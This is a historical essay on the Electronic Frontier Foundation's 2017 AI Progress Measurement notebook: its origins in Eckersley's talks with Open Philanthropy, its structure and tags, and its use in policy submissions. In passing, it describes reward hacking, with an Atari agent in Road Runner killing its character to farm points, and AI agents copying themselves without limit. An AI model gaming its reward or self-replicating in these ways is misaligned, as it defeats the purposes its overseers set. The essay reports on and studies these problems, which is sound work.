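# Why the Electronic Frontier Foundation Began Measuring AI Progress in 2017

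## Why a digital rights group took up AI, 2015 to 2016

In June 2017, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) put the AI Progress Measurement project online, a collection of results from artificial intelligence research. It showed how computer systems scored on standard tests in areas such as image recognition, translation and game playing, and how the scores had changed over the years. Two EFF technologists, Peter Eckersley and Yomna Nasser, built it as a notebook, a web document that mixes text, program code and charts, and titled it *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (2017).

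EFF is a US nonprofit, active since 1990, that defends civil liberties in digital technology. Eckersley described its work in May 2015 to Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. According to the published notes, *A conversation with Peter Eckersley* (2015), the largest part of EFF's budget went to test cases, which are lawsuits meant to settle a point of law for everybody. One of them challenged the FBI's national security letters, which force the recipient to hand over information and make it a crime to tell anyone about the letter. EFF also campaigned by urging people to call their member of Congress, lobbying companies and explaining technical and legal questions to the public. Its third and newest kind of work was writing software.

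Eckersley led that software work. He joined in 2006 as a staff technologist, a job that then consisted largely of advising the lawyers and activists, according to EFF's obituary of him. He and a colleague, Seth Schoen, began building tools as well. The team grew from two people when he arrived to about ten by May 2015, counting contractors and part-timers, in an organisation of about 70. Its products included HTTPS Everywhere and Let's Encrypt, which spread encryption on the web, and Privacy Badger, a privacy tool for browsers. Eckersley held a doctorate in computer science and law from the University of Melbourne, according to *Peter Eckersley's homepage*, and part of his job was translating between the two fields. *Peter Eckersley*, a USENIX conference biography, describes a team that looked for technologies dangerous to users' freedoms and explained "gadgets to lawyers and policymakers".

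Nasser had a similar background. She had a mathematics degree from the University of Waterloo and was once a core contributor to Certbot, another of EFF's encryption projects, according to USENIX's *Yomna Nasser*. The Berkman Klein Center's *Yomna Nasser*, her profile at Harvard's internet research centre, lists her interests as cryptography, privacy and phone surveillance.

### What Eckersley told a funder

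Open Philanthropy talked with Eckersley at least three times between May 2015 and May 2016, while it was looking into the risks of advanced AI. The published notes are the best evidence of what he thought about AI before the tracker existed. But they are a funder's summaries of conversations on subjects that interested it, so they are a poor guide to how much of EFF's time AI took up.

The first talk started from EFF's existing concerns, especially surveillance. The US National Security Agency (NSA) appeared to collect and store email in bulk, and its analysts needed a warrant to read messages that were clearly between Americans. Eckersley saw a gap in that rule. A machine learning program could search all the stored email to pick out the accounts for which the agency should seek a warrant, before any court had looked at the case. As far as outsiders could tell, the agency's lawyers might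 allow this. EFF was pushing for a legal ruling against it. Some US police departments were already using machine learning to decide where to send officers.

He considered several possible safeguards for autonomous weapons and found flaws in most of them. A drone could carry a shutdown code, but its owner could defeat it by shorting a fuse or wrapping the antenna in aluminium foil. A rule that a human must approve each attack would achieve little if the human approved everything. He also favoured having the government publicly report how many drones it had, how many were armed and what the armed ones had attacked. EFF was already using freedom of information requests to get facts about drones from local governments and police.

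The talk then turned to topics marked as speculation in the notes, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could do the full range of intellectual tasks people can. Most AI development happened privately inside large companies, and Eckersley saw a risk that power would become concentrated in a small group. More open development might reduce that risk, but he wanted its downsides weighed too. A year later he was more cautious, and said developers should share AI programs openly only if they could be sure this would not lead to an evolutionary contest in which an aggressive program copied itself and crowded out the rest.

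In August 2015 Open Philanthropy asked Eckersley a narrower question: which security problems would matter once AI was much more capable, and might need decades of work beforehand? Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley* (2015) gives several answers. An attacker might exploit the learned habits of an AI that guards a system, much as a con artist exploits a human guard. An AI that keeps a power grid stable becomes a danger to the grid. Nearly all of these systems would run on hardware that Eckersley thought engineers would have to rebuild from the ground up. He also said that if engineers had to establish separately that each complex system was trustworthy, they might need to study it for years before using it, whereas general methods could cut that to months.

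Timing came up again in May 2016, when Eckersley and his colleague Jeremy Gillula spoke with Open Philanthropy. *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley and Dr. Jeremy Gillula* (2016) deals largely with the theft of AI systems. A program freely connected to the internet would be extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to protect, and an AI company would need roughly ten years to build adequate defences against expert thieves. Gillula expected AI to progress through a steady series of software releases in which the significant moments would be hard to spot. Important developments would probably come with one to two years' notice.

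The notes give the two numbers separately and neither man connects them there, but needing ten years to prepare with at most two years' warning is a strong argument for watching the field closely. Nobody proposed collecting test scores in any of the three conversations. According to the May 2016 notes, EFF considered AI safety "an experimental area" and was open to exploring certain issues "on a contractual basis", meaning that somebody would pay for the work.

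### The hacking contest

The two men had also raised a more immediate worry with Open Philanthropy, about a contest that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research arm, was preparing. In the contest, called the Cyber Grand Challenge, programs would hack one another without human help. Eckersley and Gillula raised the worry publicly on the day of the final, 4 August 2016, in a blog post with Nate Cardozo, an EFF attorney, as Nextgov's *A word of caution for DARPA's cyber challenge champ* (2016) reported.

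In the post, EFF called the contest "very cool, very innovative" and possibly a little dangerous. The competing programs searched software for flaws, then patched or exploited what they found. Such tools could help defenders, who have to find every flaw, while an attacker needs only one. They could also power a new kind of worm that finds new flaws as it spreads itself from machine to machine. Automatic patching would not stop it everywhere, because many cheap internet-connected devices cannot receive updates.

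EFF asked researchers to take precautions in proportion to the risk and to hold a conference on the subject, like the one geneticists held in 1975 at Asilomar in California. It did not ask DARPA to stop. It thought extreme measures were unnecessary for the time being, because DARPA had written a simplified operating system for the contest and the programs would need heavy changes to attack ordinary computers. EFF was concerned that a contest a few years later might target commonplace software. Following its advice therefore meant keeping track of how far the technology had advanced. In *Tagged "ai"*, the list of AI writings on Eckersley's website, this post is the last entry, directly below the announcement of the tracker.

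### An earlier case of keeping score

EFF had published measurements before it took up AI. In November 2013, after the leaks by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, it began rating 18 internet companies on encryption. EFF (2013) listed five practices and charted which companies followed each. One was STARTTLS, a method of encrypting email as it travels between two providers' servers. It works only if both servers support it. Otherwise the message crosses the internet in readable form, so each company without STARTTLS weakens the protection of other companies' customers.

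EFF meant the chart to influence the companies themselves. Kurt Opsahl, an EFF attorney, told Threatpost that it was "positive encouragement" and that companies might encrypt more if they saw others getting good reports. Several companies soon wrote to EFF about improvements they had made or planned, and EFF updated the chart, giving credit for concrete plans as well as finished work.

Four of the 18 companies used STARTTLS at the start, and more than twice as many did a year later, "thanks in part to EFF's involvement" (EFF, 2014). In an earlier post, EFF (2014) went further and said it believed "most or all" of a group of companies including Yahoo, Twitter, LinkedIn and Facebook had acted in response to the report. Google's figures for Gmail showed the encrypted share of mail exchanged with other providers rising from 33% to 58% in the months after December 2013. In 2015, Eckersley told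 Open Philanthropy that the share of mail providers using encryption had risen from about one third to two thirds. (Google counted messages and the notes refer to providers, so the two figures measure different things.) He added that engineers at three or four of the top 20 email providers had thanked EFF because the campaign had enabled them to get encryption adopted at their companies.

Eckersley himself reported those thanks, which are the most direct evidence that the scorecard had an effect. The companies had another strong reason to encrypt their mail, because the leaks had just shown that the NSA was tapping the cables between Google's and Yahoo's data centres. No one can say how many would have done it without the scorecard. Still, by 2015 the leader of EFF's software team believed that a public table of results could change what engineers did. EFF did not name the scorecard as a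 model when it launched the tracker, and the resemblance may be coincidental.

### The grant

In November 2016, six months after the conversation about contractual work, Open Philanthropy recommended a $199,000 grant to EFF, titled *Electronic Frontier Foundation — Artificial Intelligence Scenarios and Social Impacts*. The grant was for "preliminary work on policy-relevant questions related to progress in artificial intelligence", led by Eckersley. Open Philanthropy thought his background in technology policy and advocacy made him a good candidate. The grant was part of its programme on potential risks from advanced AI, as Good Ventures' *Electronic Frontier Foundation — AI Scenarios and Social Impacts* also states. In the notebook, Eckersley and Nasser acknowledged Open Philanthropy's support for the project. They did not name a grant, but it was probably this one.

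The grant does not establish why EFF built the tracker. Open Philanthropy funded the work because it was concerned about advanced AI and wanted policy questions about progress investigated. The grant probably also explains the timing, since EFF had said it would take up such work if funded. But Open Philanthropy's description mentions neither benchmarks nor a public database, and a series of papers or workshops would have fitted it just as well. There is no record of whether Eckersley proposed a tracker or thought of it after the money came. Nor does the grant prove that EFF shared its funder's priorities. The post on the hacking contest is better evidence of EFF's own interest, because EFF addressed it to the public three months before the award.

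### Scores in many places

A benchmark is a fixed test, usually a dataset with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. In MNIST, one of the simplest, a program has to identify handwritten digits, and its score is the percentage it gets wrong. The best programs of 1998 had error rates of 0.7% to 0.8%, according to *Performance Trends in AI* (Constantin, 2017). Within five years the best rate was 0.4%. The lowest error rate in *Classification datasets results*, a table kept by the computer vision researcher Rodrigo Benenson, is 0.21%, from a 2013 paper. Because the test stays the same, these results are comparable, and a chart of them shows the pace of progress on this one narrow task.

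Whether such a chart shows progress slowing or holding steady can depend on its scale. Sarah Constantin first wrote that progress in image recognition was slowing down, because gains in accuracy on ImageNet, a much harder picture-sorting contest, had become small. Readers pointed out that accuracy cannot pass 100%, so the gains have to shrink. Cutting errors from 8% to 4% adds four points of accuracy, while cutting them from 2% to 1% adds only one, though both halve the number of mistakes. The usual remedy is to plot the negative logarithm of the error rate, so that every halving counts as an equal step. Constantin added a correction at the top of her post, saying that on this scale ImageNet results had improved along a roughly straight line from 2010 to 2016, with a jump in 2012, when deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) arrived.

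People who wanted figures like these in 2016 had to know where to look. One source was Benenson's *Who is the best at X ?*, which covered only computer vision: classifying images, detecting objects and pedestrians, and estimating body pose. He built it because he was annoyed by papers that left the best competing methods out of their comparisons. Volunteers sent in results, and he checked each entry once. It was a tool for researchers, and he offered no view on where AI was heading.

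In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Katja Grace (2013) studied past progress for clues to how algorithms might improve after the arrival of AGI. The six domains included chess and Go programs, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulations and some machine learning. She asked how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from faster computers, and found that better methods had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as hardware. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the report, had collected the data to study how an "intelligence explosion", a runaway self-improvement of AI, might unfold.

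Two other people were gathering data when EFF's grant began. In December 2016, Clark (2016) wondered in his weekly newsletter, *Import AI*, whether AI research was still making rapid early gains or was close to the point where breakthroughs become rare. He asked readers to email him ideas for assessing its progress. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, had been extrapolating the scores of programs that play Atari video games, and in a January 2017 post he promised to publish his data soon. The notebook credits the two men with a joint collection of progress measurements.

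Constantin's survey, from the same month, was the broadest of these. She charted progress in chess, Go, Atari games, image and speech recognition, translation and several language tasks, and asked whether deep learning had broken the earlier trend in each. It clearly had for images and speech, but she saw no such break for strategy games or language. She also found no evidence that the algorithms of the day would lead to general AI in the near future.

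None of these collections covered the whole field, and their formats differed. Benenson recorded percentages, Grace compared algorithms with hardware, and Constantin drew graphs for a blog post. EFF complained at the launch that there was no "good single place" to find the best results. Eckersley and Nasser began by merging data from all of these sources, along with a Swedish record of chess programs' ratings and separate surveys of speech recognition, reading comprehension and answering questions about images.

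## The launch in June 2017 and the reasons given for it

EFF launched the tracker on 20 June 2017 with a blog post titled *Help EFF Track the Progress of AI and Machine Learning*. Eckersley also announced it that day on Slashdot, a technology news site. In *EFF Launches New AI Progress Measurement Project*, he described a pilot project that divided the field into subproblems, such as game playing and computer vision, and tracked the scores in each. He hoped the data would improve discussion of AI's social implications, transparency, safety and security.

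Eckersley wrote the post with Gennie Gebhart, a colleague at EFF, according to *Calling All Machine Learning Researchers* (Davis, 2017), published two days later in the trade publication InformationWeek. Eckersley and Nasser were the notebook's original authors. An early version credits Gebhart and Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, as contributors. Eckersley and Nasser later added Dustin Schwenk and Yann Bayle, whose database of music tracks supplied one of the tests.

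The first press reports were brief. Davis called the project "a bit of a reality check" and mostly repeated EFF's own words. Grossman (2017), in *News digest*, gave it one sentence in a bulletin for the Open Society Foundations, which had funded EFF. Both treated the launch as an appeal to machine learning researchers and said little about what EFF would do with the data.

### The argument in the post

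EFF began by asking how much of the talk about AI was hype, and which problems machine learning had solved, which it was close to solving, and which were still exceptionally hard. There was plenty of evidence elsewhere that people were confused about this, though the post contains none. Judging by the replies on Slashdot, one reader put AI's progress at 0% because computers only follow rules. Someone from the project, probably Eckersley, answered with links to the tracker's data on Atari games, reading comprehension and questions about images, tasks where the rules are missing or hard to discover.

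Companies made the opposite mistake. In October 2016 Microsoft announced that its software transcribed recorded phone calls as accurately as people did. Researchers at IBM and the company Appen then showed that people were more accurate than Microsoft had claimed. Microsoft had to cut its error rate by another 12% before it repeated the announcement in August 2017, according to the WIRED article *Do We Need a Speedometer for Artificial Intelligence* (2017).

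EFF also said that no single place listed the best results, and the post does support this claim. EFF had pieced its data together from existing collections and taken the rest from research papers. Some of the hardest problems had no good dataset or benchmark, so nobody could have listed a result for them.

EFF then said its own interest was "primarily from a policy perspective". It wanted to know which types of AI it needed to start engaging with on "legal, political, and technical safety fronts". It was also "just excited" to see what computers were learning to do. The post does not explain how EFF could tell from a test score that some kind of AI called for a lawsuit or a campaign. In 2015, Eckersley worried about police departments using machine learning to decide where to send officers. The danger lay in how the police used the software, and he could have learned little about that from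 a new benchmark record.

Miles Brundage, whose data the notebook included, pointed to a similar gap soon after the launch in an openDemocracy interview, *Gains from AI could mean humans live for leisure some day*. He said that the tracker and similar projects would provide plenty of data, but that there was still no good framework for thinking about it. It was hard, he said, to tell how much progress in Atari games mattered compared with progress in speech recognition. Eckersley and Nasser seem to have known this. They wrote in the notebook that they were ultimately most interested in the likely implications of AI, but that "to begin with" they were concentrating on gathering data.

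In the post, EFF argued more broadly that journalists, policymakers and technology users all needed to understand the state of the field. It said that machine learning was already part of everyday life and could violate privacy, threaten safety and perpetuate injustice when badly designed or badly used. People therefore had to anticipate such risks rather than "playing catch-up". EFF cited no cases of these harms in the post. In the notebook, Eckersley and Nasser were a little more specific, calling biased decisions by scoring and machine learning systems "severe and widespread" in areas including criminal justice, education, insurance and lending.

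Policymakers may not need benchmark results to address such harms. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told WIRED he was "not sure how useful it'll be". He thought decision-makers needed a high-level grasp of the technology and a strong sense of values more than detailed measures of progress. Eckersley replied, in effect, that such projects would become more useful with time. For example, data on how fast software was automating certain workers' core tasks could inform the debate about job losses. He told WIRED that EFF wanted to know the policy implications of "the real version of AI, as opposed to the speculative version".

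Calo's doubt seems right for questions that regulators already faced in 2017, such as privacy. It is weaker against EFF's hope of anticipating new questions, because a legislator can't use values or a general grasp of the technology to predict how soon machines will do something new. Eckersley's example about jobs also has a weakness, because someone would first have to match benchmarks to tasks at work, which the tracker did not do.

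EFF ended its argument by saying that the responsibility of researchers, engineers and developers includes helping to make information about their "life-changing research" widely available and understandable. It supported this moral claim only by pointing to the public's need. Researchers had already published most of what the tracker collected, but outsiders lacked a version they could follow, and the notebook only partly provided one. A journalist who opened it would find sections of program code and charts of BLEU scores, an automatic measure that compares a machine's translation with professional human ones.

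### The project's own questions and answers

Eckersley and Nasser published answers to six common questions alongside the notebook's code. They had considered other ways to present the data and decided that a notebook was the most accessible "for now". They did not track the speed or efficiency of training, though they would have liked to. They attributed missing datasets to the size of the task and the "tiny number" of people working on it.

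Their answer about how the project fitted EFF's mission repeats the post's paragraph on privacy, safety and injustice almost word for word. It connects the tracker to EFF's existing causes but does not mention the lawsuits, campaigns or software EFF used to pursue them. Any group concerned with technology and the public interest could have given it.

They confirmed, when asked, that this was an EFF project, but said they would like it to become a self-sustaining community effort backed by a coalition of organisations. While preparing the notebook, they had productive discussions, especially with people at OpenAI and at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied large-scale risks to humanity. They did not name any organisation that had agreed to join.

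The last question was when AGI would happen. "We don't know," they wrote, adding that this was not a question for the project. They were compiling data for evidence-based conversations about the state of the art in various areas of AI. This answer fits Eckersley's remark to WIRED about the speculative version of AI, and it set the tracker apart from Katja Grace's earlier report for MIRI, in which she looked for clues to what might follow AGI.

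### How the notebook organised progress

The notebook has three levels. A problem is an important kind of task that a machine might learn, and it can contain smaller problems. A metric is one way of measuring progress on a problem, usually a benchmark. A measurement is one system's score on one metric on a given date. The figures below come from a copy of the notebook with results up to 21 August 2017, and later systems have far surpassed most of them.

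One of the problems was language comprehension and question answering, which was part of the much larger problem of holding a sustained, probing conversation. Its metrics included bAbI, a reading test from Facebook with 20 categories of simple reasoning questions, such as working out which room somebody is in from a few sentences about their movements. Eckersley and Nasser entered bAbI as two metrics because researchers ran it in two ways, letting a program learn from either 10,000 or 1,000 examples of each category.

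With 10,000 examples, the best score rose from 93.4% in March 2015 to 99.7% in December 2016, and Eckersley and Nasser marked the metric as solved. With 1,000 examples, the best score was 93.6%, from June 2015, and they marked that metric as not solved. The Query-Reduction Network, the program that reached 99.7%, scored only 90.1% with 1,000 examples.

Eckersley and Nasser wanted each metric to specify both the skill that software can learn and the kind of training data it learns from, which they said was sometimes interesting too. This would avoid confusion over results such as those on bAbI, where a headline announcing that computers had passed a reading test would have been accurate for one version and wrong for the other. The kind of training data also matters for policy, because a method that needs thousands of examples is of little use for tasks where few exist.

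In all, the notebook held 57 problems, 129 metrics and 1,636 measurements. Its authors counted 61 of the metrics as solved, or nearly half, but 46 of those were Atari games, each of which had a metric to itself. (One game, Pitfall!, appears twice under different spellings.) Of the 71 other metrics, 15 were solved:

| Area | Metrics marked as solved |
|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 5 |
| Image recognition | 4 |
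| Chess and Go | 2 |
| Reading comprehension | 1 (bAbI with 10,000 examples) |
| Fairness and privacy techniques | 3 |

Some of these judgments were debatable. For example, one of the five speech metrics was Switchboard, the collection of phone calls on which Microsoft based its disputed announcement.

### Comparing tasks with human ability

Eckersley and Nasser also tagged many of the problems. Most tags named a subject, such as vision or language, but three compared the task with what people can do. The tag "agi" meant that most capable humans can do a task, so an AGI could too. "Super" meant that only the very best humans, or human organisations, can do it, and "verysuper" meant that neither can. They called human performance "a very arbitrary standard", though a familiar one.

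Assigning the "agi" tag required some judgement about human abilities. Safe exploration, which means learning that an action is catastrophic without ever trying it, got the tag because most humans acquire the ability between childhood and adolescence. Avoiding reward hacking, which means not earning a reward in a way that defeats its purpose, did not get the tag because humans manage it only partly, with addiction given as the example. By August 2017, two problems had the "super" tag and none had "verysuper".

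EFF chose not to use these tags to track how close AI was to AGI, and the totals show why that was wise. Only two of the 27 problems tagged "agi" were solved, but 56 of the 112 metrics belonging to those problems were, many of them for Atari games. The same data could therefore suggest that machines were halfway to AGI or had barely started, depending on whether one counted metrics or problems.

### Safety, fairness and privacy

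Eleven problems in the tracker had the "safety" tag in August 2017, and none was solved. Ten had no metric. The other was detecting pedestrians, cyclists and obstacles, which matters for self-driving cars. Eckersley and Nasser had listed five datasets for it but had not yet imported the results. So although the tracker could show how fast programs were improving at Atari games, it had no scores for any of the safety problems.

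Eckersley nevertheless told WIRED that the data supported the idea that the safety and security of AI systems was "a relevant and perhaps even urgent field of research". There were no safety scores, so he was presumably reasoning from rapid progress in other areas. That progress is a fair reason to do safety research, but it is not evidence of whether safety was improving.

The notebook deliberately included problems that had no metric. Of its 57 problems, 34 had none, either because nobody had entered one or because none existed in the open literature. Eckersley and Nasser expected to have to start proposing some metrics themselves, and they invited readers to use the notebook to look for problems that needed new tests.

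They took five of the safety problems from a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, including safe exploration and reward hacking. A later version of the notebook illustrates reward hacking with the Atari game Road Runner, in which a program might deliberately kill its character to stay on the first level, where it could score more points than on the second. In an experiment by Saunders and colleagues, human oversight prevented this.

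Two other entries matched concerns that Eckersley had voiced before the launch. One was how to prevent an AI agent from copying itself without limit, which he had discussed with Open Philanthropy in 2016. The other was finding security bugs in software, the skill at the centre of DARPA's hacking contest. It was the only problem tagged "unsafe", and it was also tagged "safety" because programs that were good at finding bugs might make the world either safer or less safe.

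On fairness, the notebook listed the broad problem of building systems that recognise and avoid biased decisions, but had no metric for it. It marked as solved the narrower problem of correcting a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) for its effects on particular groups. The two metrics for this narrower problem were methods for equalising error rates. One gives every group the same rate of false positives (cases the program wrongly flags), and the other also equalises the rate of missed cases. (The notebook called the second standard "demographic parity", a name that researchers normally use for giving each group the same share of a given prediction.) "Solved" meant that a published technique existed, not that courts or lenders were using it. The notebook's remark about severe and widespread bias implies that many were not.

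Privacy was the subject closest to EFF's older work, but Eckersley and Nasser wrote that many of the interesting privacy problems would come from choices about how to apply the technology "rather than a lack of algorithmic progress". A table of scores cannot capture those choices, so they tracked only the privacy problems that better algorithms could solve. One was training a system on private data without transferring sensitive facts into it. They marked this as solved by federated learning, in which a model learns from data that stays on users' devices and only model updates leave them.

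The other privacy entry, which had no metric, concerns people who guard their privacy by using false names and email addresses or installing software that blocks online trackers. An algorithm might treat them unfairly as a result, and protecting them would be difficult because they are hard to identify. This entry is the most recognisably from EFF, which made such software itself. A company's research laboratory would have been less likely to list the problem.

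### Open data and outside help

EFF wanted other people to reuse the notebook and add to it. Much of it was plain data, which copyright does not cover. EFF released its own text under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and adapt it, even commercially, if they give credit and share the result on the same terms. The code was also available under the GNU General Public License, a standard licence for free software. Anyone who wanted only the numbers could download them in a single file.

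Adding data was harder at first. Contributors had to install the notebook software, copy the project from GitHub (a site where programmers share code), change a setting so that simultaneous edits did not clash, and submit their changes for approval. Microsoft's online alternative garbled some characters and could not fetch details of papers automatically. Contributors therefore had to be comfortable with programmers' tools, which suited the researchers EFF was addressing but kept out most of the journalists and policymakers it hoped to inform. Later in 2017, Eckersley and Nasser put an edit link beside every table of results.

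Eckersley and Nasser also told contributors to focus new entries on scores at or near the best of their time, and to date each score by the version of the paper in which it first appeared. They admitted that they had not carefully checked which version that was for roughly their first 100 measurements. They asked contributors to cite the exact version of a paper after checking it, so that everyone could see which older entries still needed checking.

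## How EFF used the tracker in policy debate, 2017 to 2018

EFF cited the tracker to lawmakers eleven weeks after the launch. On 29 June 2017, the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK parliament, had appointed a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of advances in AI. The committee's *Call for evidence* (2017) invited anyone to submit up to six sides of A4 as written evidence by 6 September, the date on EFF's submission.

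Eckersley, Gillula and Williams (2017), in *Comments of Electronic Frontier Foundation*, answered six of the committee's questions. The first two were how AI would develop over the next 5, 10 and 20 years and whether the excitement about it was warranted. EFF had asked similar questions in its launch post. They offered the tracker as "some initial studies of the pace of technical progress" and warned that any such forecast was highly uncertain. They said the data showed "rapid advances on a very wide range of problems" and that influxes of talent, resources and computing power would probably continue the trend. They also wrote that machine learning could have significant economic effects in a growing number of areas within 20 years, and that there was "some possibility of drastically transformative AI technologies" in 10 to 30 years.

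Only the statement about rapid advances came from the tracker, and it slightly overstated what the data showed. More than half of the problems in the notebook had no metric that August, so the data could not show progress on them. The tracker also did not record how much talent or money was entering the field. Eckersley and colleagues wrote that there was evidence for the longer forecasts but did not identify it. Their claim about transformative AI would also be hard to disprove, since "some possibility" is compatible with none arriving by 2047.

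### Recommendations about systems already in use

Most of the submission concerned harms that were already happening. Eckersley and colleagues described a hypothetical program that predicts how well people will do in education. If it has no information about how intelligent or studious they are, or what support they can get, it may learn to rely on their postal codes, and then it will underrate hard-working people from poor areas. Statisticians call this omitted variable bias. EFF was generally sceptical of regulating technology, but it thought bias by race, gender and other characteristics was serious enough for the government to consider an exception, such as a law requiring organisations to measure and report such bias where automated decisions significantly affected people's lives.

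The tracker was of little use here. As far as EFF knew, the well-demonstrated problems were in comparatively simple systems such as regression models, which are statistical formulas for predicting an outcome from known facts. Eckersley and Nasser collected results at or near the best in AI research, but a court or insurer could do considerable harm with far less advanced software. The notebook marked two techniques for equalising error rates as solved. But in their evidence to the Lords, Eckersley and colleagues cautioned that methods for correcting bias do not fix a model built from inherently biased data. They added that several standards of fairness are incompatible with one another, so an organisation might have to choose one, justify the choice and report how far its system departed from the others.

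On surveillance, they compared the present with East Germany, which had recruited one informant for every 6.5 citizens. A state had once needed that many people to watch everybody, but machine learning was removing the need. EFF wanted machine learning programs to have access to a person's data only with that person's consent and control, or with a proper warrant. Eckersley had raised the same worry about surveillance with Open Philanthropy in 2015. The worry depends on what machines can do, but the necessary abilities were already in use, so it required no forecasting.

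EFF wanted more transparency where the stakes were higher. It wanted complete openness for systems that make financial decisions about people and for those that governments use, for instance to advise judges or decide who receives benefits. It argued that the public should be able to see these systems' algorithms and training data, and that the systems should undergo regular audits with published results. For search engines and news feeds, whose algorithms are often trade secrets, EFF thought it might be enough to let independent parties test for discrimination.

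The committee had also asked about the power of large companies that hold a lot of data. Eckersley and colleagues replied that machine learning needed enormous numbers of examples, and that for some tasks only large technology companies had enough. Email was one example, because nobody can properly publish a large, representative collection of private messages. They recommended that governments support open research datasets. They didn't use the notebook's results on bAbI, the reading test on which programs did much better with 10,000 examples than with 1,000, though these would have illustrated the need for many examples.

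They did mention federated learning, which the notebook counted as a solution to training on private data, but they were more guarded about it. Such techniques could "in theory" allow more sharing, they said, but probably could not close the gap between researchers at the largest companies and everyone else. Both judgments are reasonable, because the notebook recorded that a technique existed, while the Lords had asked about market power, which depends on much else.

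### Recommendations about the future

Two parts of the submission depended on AI continuing to improve. One was about jobs. Eckersley and colleagues saw some risk that the coming decades would bring far fewer well-paid jobs, or far fewer jobs altogether. EFF had no view on the solution, but urged societies to plan for the possibility. It asked whether people would accept that fewer of them worked and share resources with those who did not, or whether it would be better to create artificial work.

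The other concerned computer security. Eckersley and colleagues thought that, for the time being, most questions about sharing the planet with another kind of intelligence belonged to academic research and science fiction. They made an exception for insecure computers, which would become much more dangerous if highly transformative AI arrived. They therefore saw the possibility of such AI as a reason to spend more on secure systems now.

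This is the clearest case in the submission of a forecast supporting a specific policy, but the tracker's data at most made an existing recommendation more urgent. Eckersley had discussed insecure hardware with Open Philanthropy two years earlier, and EFF had many other reasons to want secure computers.

AI progress also mattered, less directly, to EFF's advice on regulation. EFF urged the government to regulate the effects of a system and the area in which people used it, rather than specific AI techniques. A credit score can be unfair whether or not a neural network produced it. Eckersley and colleagues added that the abilities of AI systems and the range of problems they could solve were both growing rapidly. This strengthens the case against regulating specific techniques, because such rules may soon be out of date.

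Measurements might have helped more with a question raised by the EU's new data protection law. The law contained a "right to explanation" for automated decisions, and researchers did not yet know how much less accurate a complex neural network would have to be to provide good explanations. Eckersley and colleagues were optimistic where the inputs were easy to describe. For example, an insurer could tell a customer that her premium was lower partly because she was younger, female and rarely drove in high-risk places. They were less sure about images and video. They advised the UK to treat the EU rule as an experiment, and to strengthen or change its own rules depending on whether explanatory techniques improved. A legislator who followed this advice would need regular reports on research into those techniques, much like what EFF was trying to produce with the tracker, though EFF did not suggest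 using it for this purpose.

The committee published its report in 2018. According to *Artificial Intelligence in the UK*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird, the committee favoured more transparency and greater personal control over data, and saw no need for a dedicated AI regulator. EFF could have welcomed much of this, but many organisations held these broad positions, so the overlap is poor evidence that EFF's submission had any effect, and even weaker evidence that the tracker did.

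### Whether officials needed the figures

The submission is a useful test of the disagreement in *Do We Need a Speedometer for Artificial Intelligence*. Ryan Calo took AI policy seriously and had recently proposed a detailed roadmap of its issues, but he doubted that officials needed detailed measures of progress. Eckersley gave the debate about job losses as an example of their use.

Calo was right about most of what EFF asked the Lords to do. A peer could have followed the arguments about bias, warrants and audits without seeing any benchmarks, and EFF itself advised concentrating on effects. Eckersley and colleagues cited no benchmark scores even when they discussed jobs.

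Yet Calo also relied on a view of how far AI had come. In an essay quoted in The Irish Times' *Sorry Elon Musk machines will not win* (2017), he wrote that nothing in the current literature suggested AI could fully model the intelligence of even "a lower mammal". He used this to explain why claims of an approaching AI apocalypse came almost exclusively from people without formal training in the field, such as the entrepreneur Elon Musk. EFF had built the tracker to inform claims like Calo's about the state of research. Three weeks after the article appeared, EFF told the Lords that transformative AI was possible within 10 to 30 years.

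Strictly, the two statements are compatible, since Calo was describing the literature of 2017 and EFF was looking decades ahead. But they support different decisions about how much to spend on preparing. The tracker could not settle the matter because it measured separate skills, and there was no agreed way to combine them.

This was the missing framework that Miles Brundage had described to openDemocracy. He added that even if people agreed on the right measure, they would still need to know how steadily it improved and how much of the improvement came from better algorithms, faster hardware, more data or better software. He was testing himself with one-year forecasts. His 2016 predictions for Atari games had turned out "pretty well", and those for 2017 seemed to be on track, but he was starting to think he had been too optimistic about speech recognition. If people could not forecast reliably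 one year ahead, he said, they would probably have even more trouble with longer periods. The same caution applies to EFF's timeframe of 10 to 30 years.

Brundage also gave a reason to be careful with Eckersley's example about jobs. A machine that can do a task may still not take it over, because customers may pay extra for a human or the law may require one. To predict job losses, an economist would need to know about wages, customers and laws as well as scores. The data is still useful because anyone estimating which jobs are at risk has to start from some idea of what machines can do, and in 2017 that idea was often a guess.

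More than a year later, Eckersley was still debating how to interpret the data. In October 2018, he discussed privacy and then his work on measuring AI with host Julia Galef on the Rationally Speaking podcast, in the episode *Tough choices on privacy and artificial intelligence*. They disagreed about how much reason for optimism recent progress gave.

### The report on malicious use

In February 2018, the tracker's data appeared in a more prominent policy document, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), which examined how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to do harm. The paper considered only technology that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or was plausible within five years. Its 26 authors came from universities, companies and nonprofits, and Eckersley, representing EFF, was fifth in a list ordered by contribution.

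*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* gave the example of spear phishing, in which a fraudster writes a message tailored to a particular victim. Tailored messages work better than mass mailings but take more labour, so attackers have had to choose between reaching many people and deceiving a few more effectively. AI could let them send tailored messages to many people. The paper also discussed drones, imitated voices, automated propaganda and mass surveillance.

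"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", a 2018 report, used the tracker near the beginning to show how quickly AI was improving. It reprinted the tracker's graph of results on ImageNet, an image-classification contest, as it stood on 25 August 2017. In about five years, the best programs had gone from labelling around 70% of the images correctly to 98%, compared with a human benchmark of 95%. The report called such gains early indicators of AI's potential. It added that the techniques behind them were often general, so it would not be surprising if machines soon became competent at more tasks that matter for security.

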